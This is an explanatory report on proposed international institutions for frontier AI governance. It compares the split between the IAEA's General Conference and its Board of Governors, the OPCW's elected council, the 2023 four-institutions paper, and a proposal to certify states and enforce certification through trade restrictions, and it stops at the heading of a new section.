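# Proposals for International Frontier AI Institutions That Combine an Assembly of All States with a Board of AI Powers

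## How an assembly and a board share power, and five questions to ask of each proposal

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies in a few countries build these systems, but the risks can cross borders. Since 2020, researchers, a UN advisory body and several governments have published designs for international institutions to govern them, and the same difficulty keeps arising. An institution that leaves out most states will struggle to claim that it acts for the world, but states that have frontier AI may never join one where a majority without it can outvote them.

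One common answer is to divide the institution into two organs. Any state may join, and every member sits in a universal assembly, usually with one vote. A smaller organ, here called a capability-holder board, makes most of the decisions and reserves some or all of its seats for those able to build frontier AI or supply its key inputs, such as advanced chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has divided power this way since 1957, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an IAEA for superintelligence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, has a milder version of the same structure.

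### Why split an institution in two

States had this argument in 1956 while negotiating the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs it from the agency's archives. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, wanted guaranteed seats for producers, calling them the states "without whom there would be no Agency". Burma feared a monopoly. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Many delegations wanted the assembly to rank above the board and elect most of its members.

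Belgium's point was that an agency of this kind needs the consent of particular states, because it depends on what they hand over or stop doing, and they can stay away. The drafters wrote this into the Statute, which could take effect only once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's point was about acceptance, and the drafters addressed it partly by spreading the privileged seats across regions. India received one of these seats on the first board, and by 1969 its delegate was welcoming a formula that "realistically combined" geography with the continuous participation of the most advanced states.

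Speed is the other reason for a small board. When IAEA members debated a board of 44 in the 1980s, the United States circulated a paper predicting that consensus would be harder to reach, the chair would have more work, costs would rise, and the board would slowly turn from an executive body into a second legislature. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a larger board would satisfy regions that felt shut out and make the agency more transparent. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, describes much the same trade-off, noting that clubs such as the G7 can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. An AI board that included both the United States and China would be small but not like-minded, so it may not be fast.

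### The IAEA's two organs

All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. Under the IAEA Statute the Conference may discuss anything within the agency's scope, but on most subjects it can only recommend. The Board of Governors, with 35 members, has the authority to carry out the agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the Conference. On the main questions the two organs divide the work like this:

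| Matter | Board of Governors | General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new member | Recommends | Approves |
| Budget | Submits estimates, by a two-thirds vote | Approves by a two-thirds vote, or returns the estimates with recommendations |
| Director General | Appoints for four years and supervises | Approves the appointment |
| Breach of safeguards | Makes the finding, demands a remedy, reports to all members and the UN, may cut off assistance | Has no part in the finding |
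| Suspending a persistent violator | Recommends | Decides by a two-thirds vote |
| Amending the Statute | Submits observations | Approves by a two-thirds vote, after which two-thirds of all members must accept |

Safeguards, in the fourth row, are the monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that members keep their commitments. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

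The Board acts first on nearly every matter, and the Conference holds something close to a veto. The Conference can refuse a budget but cannot write one, and it cannot suspend a violator that the Board declines to name. A deadlocked Conference need not stop the agency, because inspectors' reports go to the Board whether or not the Conference can agree on a text. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) relays a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna that the September 2026 Conference failed to adopt any of its five customary resolutions.

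### Who gets a seat on the Board of Governors

Article VI of the Statute sets out two routes to the Board, the first of which is designation. Each year the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which expressly includes the production of source materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten comes from a given area, the Board adds the most advanced member in that area.

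Article VI therefore sets no fixed number of designated seats. If the ten leading states come from *k* of the eight areas, there are 10 + (8 − *k*) seats. Mayhew puts the number in practice at thirteen, which means the ten leaders come from five areas and the correction adds three more states, one from each of the other areas.

The General Conference elects members to the other 22 seats. Twenty follow a regional quota: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for the two remaining areas outside North America. The other two float among groups of regions. Elected members serve two years and cannot hold the same kind of seat in the next term. The Conference elected eleven members in September 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), and another eleven in September 2026, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*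 (2026). These two overlapping classes make 22, and the thirteen designated members bring the Board to 35.

On the first Board, in 1957, designated members outnumbered elected ones thirteen to ten. Amendments since then have added elected seats and left the number of designated seats about the same. Even so, the Board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership. It seated 23 of about 60 members in 1957, and the agency now has around 180.

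A designated member serves for one year, but the current designated members sit on the Board that chooses the next ones, and nothing in the Statute bars a state from returning indefinitely. During the 1969 review, the United States itself spoke of "11 de facto permanent members", and Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". This arrangement gives a powerful state considerable protection, because the General Conference has no vote on designations. When the Board made its designations for 2026–27, the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's territorial integrity, but acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.

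States have never agreed on how to measure which countries are "most advanced". In 1956 Egypt asked that countries claiming the status prove it. A working group in 1988 set out six ways to apportion seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source material and financial contribution. It concluded that there was "futility" in relying on any single factor. An expert group set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weigh them. The rule has survived because the Board decides which countries qualify. A new AI body would have no outgoing board to make the first selection, so its founders would need a list of names, a preparatory commission (the IAEA used one) or a measurable test. The obvious test is a compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation above which special rules apply. Computation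 is easier to measure than nuclear advancement, but the test would still rely on a single factor.

### Industry seats at the OPCW

The drafters of the chemical weapons ban gave industrial weight a softer form. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the assembly, called the Conference of the States Parties, elects all 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. Regional groups put the names forward. Within each region's allotment, some seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industry, judged by internationally reported and published data:

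| Region | Seats | Of which for chemical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |

That makes sixteen industry seats. The groups must also weigh "other regional factors" in filling them, which leaves room for bargaining.

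The OPCW's assembly, the Conference, is stronger than its counterpart in Vienna. It is the organization's principal organ, and the Executive Council must act in line with its decisions and guidelines. The Council can still approve arrangements for inspecting particular facilities without going back to the Conference, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. Decisions of substance normally need two-thirds of the Council's members. A challenge inspection, which a state demands because it suspects another of cheating, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members vote to stop it.

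Every seat on the OPCW's Executive Council is elected, so a major power can lose its place. FDD's *Ukraine Defeats Russia in Historic OPCW Election* (2023), a brief from a Washington research institute, records that Russia dropped off the Council that year for the first time in the organization's 26 years. Russia received 65 votes and needed 66, according to the Russian agency TASS, then received 56 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reports that Russia lost a fourth time in November 2026, with 46 votes, behind Poland and Estonia. Over the same years Russia kept its place in Vienna. Whether one prefers the OPCW rule probably depends on whether one worries more about a board that cannot discipline a powerful member or about a powerful state that has lost its seat and sees less reason to cooperate. For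 frontier AI, where two states matter far more than the rest, losing the cooperation of one of them looks like the larger risk.

### Forty-nine proposals and eight cases

Proposals for AI institutions are plentiful. *International AI Institutions* counts 49 and sorts them into seven families by what the institution would do:

- build scientific consensus
- build political consensus and set norms
- coordinate policy and regulation
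- enforce standards or restrictions
- stabilize a situation and respond to emergencies
- carry out joint research
- distribute benefits or access

It pairs these with 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 that other writers have rarely explored. It also warns that people who rely on decades-old models tend to underestimate how much states now prefer to extend existing bodies or sign non-binding agreements rather than found new organizations.

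A classification by function leaves the distribution of power mostly open. For example, two agencies could both enforce standards while one answers to all states and the other to five. The review lists as unsettled the voting rules, the choice between a formal body and an informal club, and how to update a mandate. The eight cases examined here, published between 2020 and 2026, bear most directly on how all states, and the few states or companies at the frontier, would share authority over AI. They include academic papers, a UN report and texts from governments. Some describe only an assembly or only a board, and some describe neither.

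The same five questions apply to each.

1. **Who may join?** Formal openness can hide a good deal. The IAEA rests on the sovereign equality of its members, yet twelve of them belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to enter one. Some AI designs go further and create membership tiers, classes of members with their own rights and duties.

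2. **Who sits on the board, and by what test?** A designated seat goes to a member for its technical capability, without an election in the assembly. It matters who applies the test, how often, and whether a company can qualify as well as a state.

3. **Who may review what?** A review right may be a right to receive information, to inspect a facility or to have a decision reconsidered. IAEA inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" relevant to their task, but the Statute confines this to the agency's own projects and to cases where states have asked for safeguards. In an AI body, a state without frontier systems might sit in the assembly and still learn nothing about the systems that worry it.

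4. **Who is bound to what?** A binding duty is an obligation in law, as opposed to a recommendation or a voluntary pledge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The states with nuclear weapons, several of them fixtures on the Board, took on no such requirement. Frontier AI turns this around, since the states whose conduct most needs checking are the ones that would hold the privileged seats.

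5. **How are decisions made, and how can the rules change?** In 1984 the IAEA's members added a designated seat for China without any debate, and China took its place at once, although the amendment entered into force only in 1990. In 1999 they approved a Board of 43. By 2025, 68 states had accepted that change out of the 120 required, and the requirement itself had risen from 96 in 2007 as new members joined. The 1999 amendment also needs an agreed list assigning every member to a region, and no such list exists. An AI institution that wrote its capability test into a treaty of this kind could be stuck for decades with the leaders of the year it was signed.

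## The 2023 paper on four institutions for advanced AI

Two months after OpenAI's leaders called for an IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023, eleven researchers from AI companies and universities published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Much of the public discussion had been about which existing agency to copy, but the paper starts with the functions that international bodies might perform. It lists eight and groups them into four institutions. It also describes the problem that an assembly of all states and a board of AI powers would together address. It proposes neither body, though a reader can rearrange its four institutions into something close to that pair.

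### Eight functions

The first four functions in the table concern research and the spread of technology. The last four concern rules and their enforcement.

| Function | Proposed institution | Existing efforts the authors listed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project | None |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union |
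| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Help states implement standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Control inputs such as chips, data and models | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Export controls on semiconductors |

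The paper also marks which functions would serve which aims. One aim is to reduce the competitive pressure that leads states to regulate too little, and only two functions, monitoring and control of inputs, receive a plain "yes" for it. Both may get harder with time. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027, and a regime that monitored only the largest projects would miss it.

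### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do, what its effects may be and how to manage them. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), along with similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. Ho and colleagues wanted this work to start early because some risks may require joint action before they occur, and experts disagreed widely about what those risks were.

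They expected the Commission to have little research to assess, whereas the latest IPCC report drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 states. They also thought the Commission could become politicized. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no equivalent of established climate science to limit political influence. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raised a similar concern about the UN's new scientific panel. He argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

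The IPCC has a partial remedy, which the paper suggests borrowing. Government representatives approve key documents line by line, but any change they request must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Governments can therefore review the wording but have much less power over the findings. The process is slow. IPCC assessments appear only every six or seven years, and a report on AI produced that way would be out of date by the time it was published, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ho and colleagues accepted that less formal panels might be needed.

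### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models, help states put them into practice and perhaps check compliance. The authors describe three degrees of checking:

- States report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- The organization reviews each state's regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this, as does the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.
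- Inspectors detect and visit large data centers, which would partly resemble IAEA safeguards.

The more intrusive the checking, the harder it would be to get states to agree to it. States might fear that rivals would cheat or that inspectors would carry secrets home. The paper suggests that these fears could be partly eased, since large computing projects are easier to find than small ones and automated monitoring might inspect a training run without exposing its contents. States would still have to negotiate the verification rules, which they managed with difficulty for chemical weapons and failed to do for biological ones.

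Standard-setting is also slow, and the organization would struggle to decide which systems it covers. By the time the paper was written, models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

To persuade states to take part, the organization could offer money, technical help, or access to AI and computing power. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

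### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced AI and make it more widely available. It resembles Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The case for it is that private developers may neglect some languages and societies, set prices that many cannot pay, or withhold the deeper access needed to build useful local applications.

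The paper also suggests a more ambitious purpose. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in a race. It could use its systems to repair vulnerable infrastructure or detect misuse, and offer access to them as a reward for joining a governance regime. The precedents for this are the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War.

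These purposes are in tension with safety. A system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous if stolen or misused, so distributing it widely could spread the threat the Collaborative was supposed to contain. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" says the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. It also says that access alone would probably do little for poor countries that lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use the technology.

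### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and model access to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

The proposed AI Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can see frontier systems being built, although joint appointments could reduce the loss. Access to models is a harder problem. Companies have good reason not to share their most valuable models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or learn how to reproduce it. The paper notes that outsiders can develop many tests through a company's ordinary online interface, while research into a model's inner workings requires the weights, though perhaps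 not those of the newest model.

### Five questions for four institutions

| | Commission | Governance Organization | Collaborative | Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join?** | Governments, ideally from every region | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Governments and companies, perhaps with conditions on safety and peaceful use | Probably led at first by the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society, with broader membership later |
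| **Who sits on the board, and by what test?** | No board specified; mostly scientists in working groups | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Who may review what?** | Governments might review key documents line by line | The organization might check states' reports, regulation or data centers | Members receive access to AI; no inspection right specified | Researchers study the models that companies agree to share |
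| **Who is bound to what?** | Nobody; reports inform policy without prescribing it | States, so far as they adopt standards or accept monitoring | Members might have to regulate more strictly or limit military AI | Companies, under access agreements they choose to sign |
| **How are decisions made, and how can the rules change?** | Possibly by consensus on key documents; amendment not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

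The paper leaves questions about boards and decision-making almost entirely open. It divides functions among bodies that suit different memberships. A scientific assessment gains from wide participation, a laboratory handling secret models has to be selective about its members, and a body distributing powerful technology may need entry conditions. The Commission has two layers, with regional balance in its main decision-making bodies and scientists in its working groups, but the scientists would serve as experts rather than as representatives of AI powers.

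The Governance Organization has no single natural membership. Its rules may need to apply everywhere, and above all in the countries whose companies lead the field. The paper suggests that broad membership matters where long-term consensus is important, while "smaller groups of frontier AI states", or like-minded states with relevant expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks at first. It does not explain how authority would later pass from the small group to the large one. Ho and colleagues also leave open which procedures could make such a body both legitimate and effective while bringing in the groups whose participation matters.

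### Why clubs may struggle to grow

Ho and colleagues warn that like-minded countries may form governance clubs, which make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that latecomers face rules written without them, and those with enough power can build a rival club instead. The Carnegie paper raises the possibility that groups such as the BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, could do this.

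FATF is the best counterexample. The G7 created it in 1989, and many states outside it now follow its standards. It publicly classifies countries by how well they cooperate, and banks tend to reduce their business with those on its blacklist. An AI club could put similar pressure on countries that need its investment or technology, but much less on China, which has its own frontier companies and can supply other countries. According to the Carnegie piece, strict Western conditions on access to AI could also push developing countries toward China. A Western club might therefore grow quite large without China, whose cooperation it most needs.

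### An assembly-and-board reading

These parts could form a two-organ institution, but this is an interpretation of the paper, and its authors do not propose it.

- **Assembly:** Every state could join. The assembly would receive the Commission's reports, approve their summaries under the IPCC's rule and adopt long-term standards.
- **Board:** Frontier AI states would run the urgent side of the Governance Organization, issuing interim standards and directing monitoring.
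- **Collaborative:** States that accepted the standards would get access to AI, which would give those without a board seat a reason to comply.
- **Safety Project:** Its researchers would develop the tests that the board's inspectors use.

The paper supports much of this design. It links broad membership to long-term consensus and small groups to urgent risks, and it treats access as an incentive to join. But its small groups act only "at first", while a board of AI powers would be permanent. The design could stay closer to the paper if the board's standards expired unless the assembly adopted them within a set period.

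The Commission also fits awkwardly, because Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers, so it would have to advise the assembly from outside. The mergers they discuss combine the Safety Project with the Commission or the Collaborative, and none includes the Governance Organization.

The paper's largest gap is the lack of a clear test for a board seat. It refers to "frontier AI states" without defining them, and a test based on the capabilities of current models would admit more states each year as those capabilities spread. The paper also leaves open whether companies would have votes. The Carnegie paper describes a precedent in the International Labour Organization, where each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. That model would give companies a formal voice in the assembly,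 but it would not by itself put the few firms that build frontier AI on the board.

### The regime complex

The Carnegie paper argues that the search for a single institutional solution had faded within a year of OpenAI's proposal, and that a less orderly "regime complex" would emerge, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes and no authority over one another. Climate change is already governed this way, through treaties, scientific panels, funds, UN agencies, and groups of states, cities and companies.

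The paper gives three reasons why a loose set of separate institutions suits AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, each institution can choose the members suited to its task, and states can begin with voluntary commitments instead of waiting years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. But because nobody is in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and states can choose whichever one suits them. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how serious these problems can become when major powers disagree.

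Ho and colleagues had already allowed for several institutions, old or new, and did not claim that their grouping was the best one. Ho's (2023) summary for Google DeepMind, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called the four models "complementary". In both papers, then, governance would involve more than one body, and the main disagreement is over whether those bodies will work together.

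The Carnegie list also has four functions, and three of them match the work of the Commission, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The fourth is collective security, which covers arms control, limits on inputs and crisis response. This splits the Governance Organization's work by separating security monitoring from ordinary standard-setting. Standard-setting would also be divided, with existing agencies writing rules for AI in their own fields, such as health or aviation, the UN setting a minimum, and groups like the G7 going further. The list keeps little of the Safety Project, calling for a survey of existing research before any consideration of an expensive joint laboratory.

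The main consequence for the assembly-and-board idea is that a regime complex could put the universal forum and the small group of AI powers in different organizations, without making the group answer to the forum. The IAEA's General Conference can refuse the Board's budget or its choice of Director General, but the UN General Assembly has no such power over the G7. The forecast of a regime complex has held up well so far, but it offers little help to anyone trying to design a way for the forum to hold the group accountable.

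### What existing bodies had taken up by late 2026

The Carnegie authors expected a scientific body to come first, with standards taking longer and collective security proving hardest. By late 2026, existing bodies had taken up the four institutions' work unevenly:

- **Consensus:** taken up by the UN's panel of forty experts, whose first thematic brief accompanied the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).
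- **Standards and monitoring:** still without a global body for frontier AI, since the leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) were asking UN members to "explore creating" one.
- **Access:** taken up in part, as more than 20 countries had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for building AI skills and capacity, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), while the Global Fund on AI was still only "proposed" in the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).
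- **Safety research:** taken up only for testing methods, by the ten-member network of government institutes described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan also has four institutions, but a different four.

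## An organization that certifies states and ties trade to certification

The four-institutions paper suggested briefly that states could refuse AI imports from countries that an international body had not certified. A month later, in August 2023, twelve researchers, several of whom had worked on that paper, developed the idea into a full regime. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine how each state regulates AI and certify those that meet a minimum standard. Certified states would then restrict trade with the rest. They call this jurisdictional certification because the certificate covers a state's whole regulatory system instead of a company or a model.

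The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, so a government could hold a certificate while running a dangerous military project. It gives three reasons for putting civilian AI first: private companies were leading the field, other civil industries already had working models of international regulation, and arms control is slow and often fails.

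### From minimum standard to trade ban

The IAIO would begin by writing minimum standards with national regulators. In the authors' example, each state would have to license three things:

- the development and deployment of models whose training takes more than, say, 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation
- data centers with more than, say, 1,000 high-grade chips

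A developer would tell its regulator in advance what data, hardware and training methods it planned to use, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the model's risks. Data-center operators would account for their chips and turn away unlicensed developers. The IAIO would have to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improved. States could choose their own legal means of meeting the standards or exceed them.

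The IAIO would then audit each state to check whether it had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. A country with a good statute but no competent inspectors would fail. Certification would require full compliance, and the proposal includes no grade between pass and fail.

Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified states would allow imports of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified states. The proposal cites groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group as precedents for the export restrictions. Members of these groups share information about sensitive sales and try to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing seller.

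In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024), one of the co-authors, distinguishes two levels of enforcement. At the basic level, each state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. At the strong level, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the state that does it, so each state would prefer that another did it. With strong enforcement, however, the punishment happens by default, and a government would have to use political capital to prevent it.

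Trager and colleagues acknowledge that strong enforcement would be harder to launch. If a few states with large markets left, the regime might fall back to the basic level or collapse. Still, a 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues gives some reason to rely on trade. It found that agreements with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The regime also would not need a treaty. The binding duties would be part of each state's domestic law, which a later government could repeal.

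### Why certify states and not companies

Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a national regulator inspects the company, and the IAIO inspects the regulator. The main reason for this arrangement is the fear that international inspectors would pass what they learned to rivals. Trager and colleagues note a belief that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. A national regulator can also punish a company quickly, whereas the IAEA has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where politics may delay a response.

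This arrangement would not keep every secret within a state's borders, because writing the standards can require sensitive information. Suppose a company finds an algorithm that needs a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO's compute threshold would then be too high, but telling the IAIO why could alert the company's rivals. The authors suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling national intelligence, such as private briefings for the director and a few staff. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it. The authors expect these measures to solve only part of the problem.

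Certifying states also means trusting governments to police their own leading companies. A government that believes it is in a race has a motive to go easy on them, and a visiting auditor might miss this if the regulator appears well run. It would help if the IAIO tracked the location and ownership of AI chips, an optional feature in the paper, because it could then compare a government's account of its industry with the hardware in the country.

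The main alternative is to certify AI systems themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favors accredited third-party certifiers, with international accreditation networks helping countries recognize each other's certificates. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a similar domestic pilot program, in which independent organizations assess AI systems against the state's goals, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Certifying systems is fairer to a careful company in a badly regulated country. But it would do little about a reckless company in the same country that never applies for a certificate, which is the case jurisdictional certification is meant to cover.

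### What the proposal borrows from planes, ships and banks

The proposal takes from ICAO, the civil aviation body, the link between an international standard and entry to national markets. ICAO publishes its audits, but countries decide whose planes to admit. In the United States this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines rather than the individual airlines, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page. China likewise recognizes foreign flight-crew licenses only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so the two rivals enforce the same rules without having to trust each other's regulators.

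The aviation penalty is milder than the one proposed for AI. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a country that fails the FAA's assessment may keep their existing US flights under closer surveillance. They cannot expand service, and airlines new to the US market cannot start flights, unless they lease planes and crews from a carrier that the FAA accepts.

The proposed central audit is modeled on that of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which informs enforcement elsewhere. The IMO cannot punish anyone, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. But the audits are slow. The IMO (2026) announced in August that it had finished its first full cycle of mandatory audits, covering 168 member states, ten years after the scheme became compulsory. At that pace, an IAIO would certify some regulators on evidence older than several generations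 of models. It would probably have to audit the few states with frontier developers far more often than the rest.

The test of whether laws work in practice comes from FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, which assesses eleven outcomes. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), only Iran, North Korea and Burma were on FATF's blacklist in October 2026, and FATF asked for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

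As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues report that compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that outside pressure changes laws but weaker evidence that the laws reduce crime, and they concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a vast increase in passengers, although better aircraft presumably explain much of the decline.

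### Who would run the IAIO

Trager and colleagues describe the organization's governance much less definitely than its enforcement. They propose no universal assembly. Any state could seek a certificate, but they do not say whether a state without one could be a member or vote.

The proposal recommends a board with representatives of frontier states, non-frontier states, and the technical and civil society communities that work on AI governance. It suggests designated seats for frontier states, like the IAEA's, but gives no number of seats and no test of which states are most advanced. The list does not include companies, although they are expected to help develop standards, and the proposal cites Gavi, whose governing body includes firms, as a possible model.

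The paper lists three ways to give powerful states more influence over decisions: votes weighted by a measure such as GDP, permanent board seats, and decisions by consensus. It does not choose among them. It also leaves the IAIO's legal form open. The main text discusses a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership, while a summary box calls the IAIO an independent non-profit.

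The paper explains part of this caution. The major powers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe aviation, which made the IAEA and ICAO easier to govern. Their interests in AI diverge more, and some may see monitoring as a chance to learn about a rival's companies.

The most important omission is who would decide on certificates. Under strong enforcement, refusing a state a certificate would trigger trade bans in every certified state. If the leading AI states could veto a refusal, they might never lose their own certificates. If a majority of other states could withdraw a certificate from the United States or China, neither would be likely to join.

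### Two states facing the same certificate

Suppose State A has no frontier developer and State B has two. Both apply for a certificate under strong enforcement, with restrictions on imports and exports.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| **What it must do** | Pass licensing laws, oversee any large data centers, and restrict AI trade with uncertified states | Do the same, and also license both developers, supervise their models and punish violations |
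| **What it gains** | Chips and models from certified states, a market for its AI products, and help with regulation | Access to certified markets, some assurance that foreign competitors face the same minimum rules, and no IAIO inspectors inside its companies |
| **What it loses by refusing** | Supplies of chips and advanced models, and perhaps sales of products that contain AI | Sales of its AI to certified states, sales of other countries' goods that use it, and imported chips |

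State A would have few companies to supervise but might still lack the experts to do it. The IAIO could monitor them on its behalf, while State A kept the power to impose penalties. This would spare it the cost of building a technical agency.

How much State A would lose by refusing depends on the wording of the import ban. Suppose one of its companies builds a medical app on a model from State B, which is certified. The ban in the paper's main text would block the app, because its supply chain includes an uncertified jurisdiction. The version in the summary box requires only that any AI used in developing a product be trained in a certified jurisdiction, so the app could pass. Most of State A's loss would then come from export controls. Without access to models from certified states, the company might switch to one from an uncertified state, and its app would then fail the summary box's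 test too.

State B would have more revenue at stake, but if hospitals and software companies in certified states relied on its models, a ban would hurt them too, and their governments would want exceptions. Certification would therefore put much more pressure on State A than on State B, although State B's companies pose most of the risk.

### Tracing AI inside goods

A customs officer cannot tell whether an AI system helped design a car door. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export controls would have to evolve. They point to the forestry industry, where auditors track certified wood from one certified trader to the next, and to new technical standards that record the origin of digital files.

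Those methods might work for a model or an online service. For the car door, the importer would depend on the manufacturer's paperwork. Certifying states simplifies the importer's task, since the importer only needs to know where the AI came from and can leave its safety to the regulator there. But models are files that anyone with access can copy and move, so a dishonest supplier could disguise their origin. The ban looks workable for AI products and services, but much less so for all the goods that AI helped to make.

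### Trade law

The paper's appendix argues that the restrictions appear compatible with international trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The agreements also contain exceptions for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favors international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

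A WTO panel might still apply a necessity test. It would weigh how important the public interest is, how much the ban serves that interest, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive option is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI.

The last part of the test looks hardest to meet. An uncertified state could argue that importers should certify individual companies, because a national ban shuts out careful firms along with careless ones. The paper says only that the answer would depend on how states designed the controls. A possible reply is that certifying foreign companies would require the intrusive inspections the proposal is meant to avoid. An exception like the FAA's leasing rule would also help, for example one admitting products from an uncertified state if they ran entirely on a certified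 state's models.

### States that had no part in the standard

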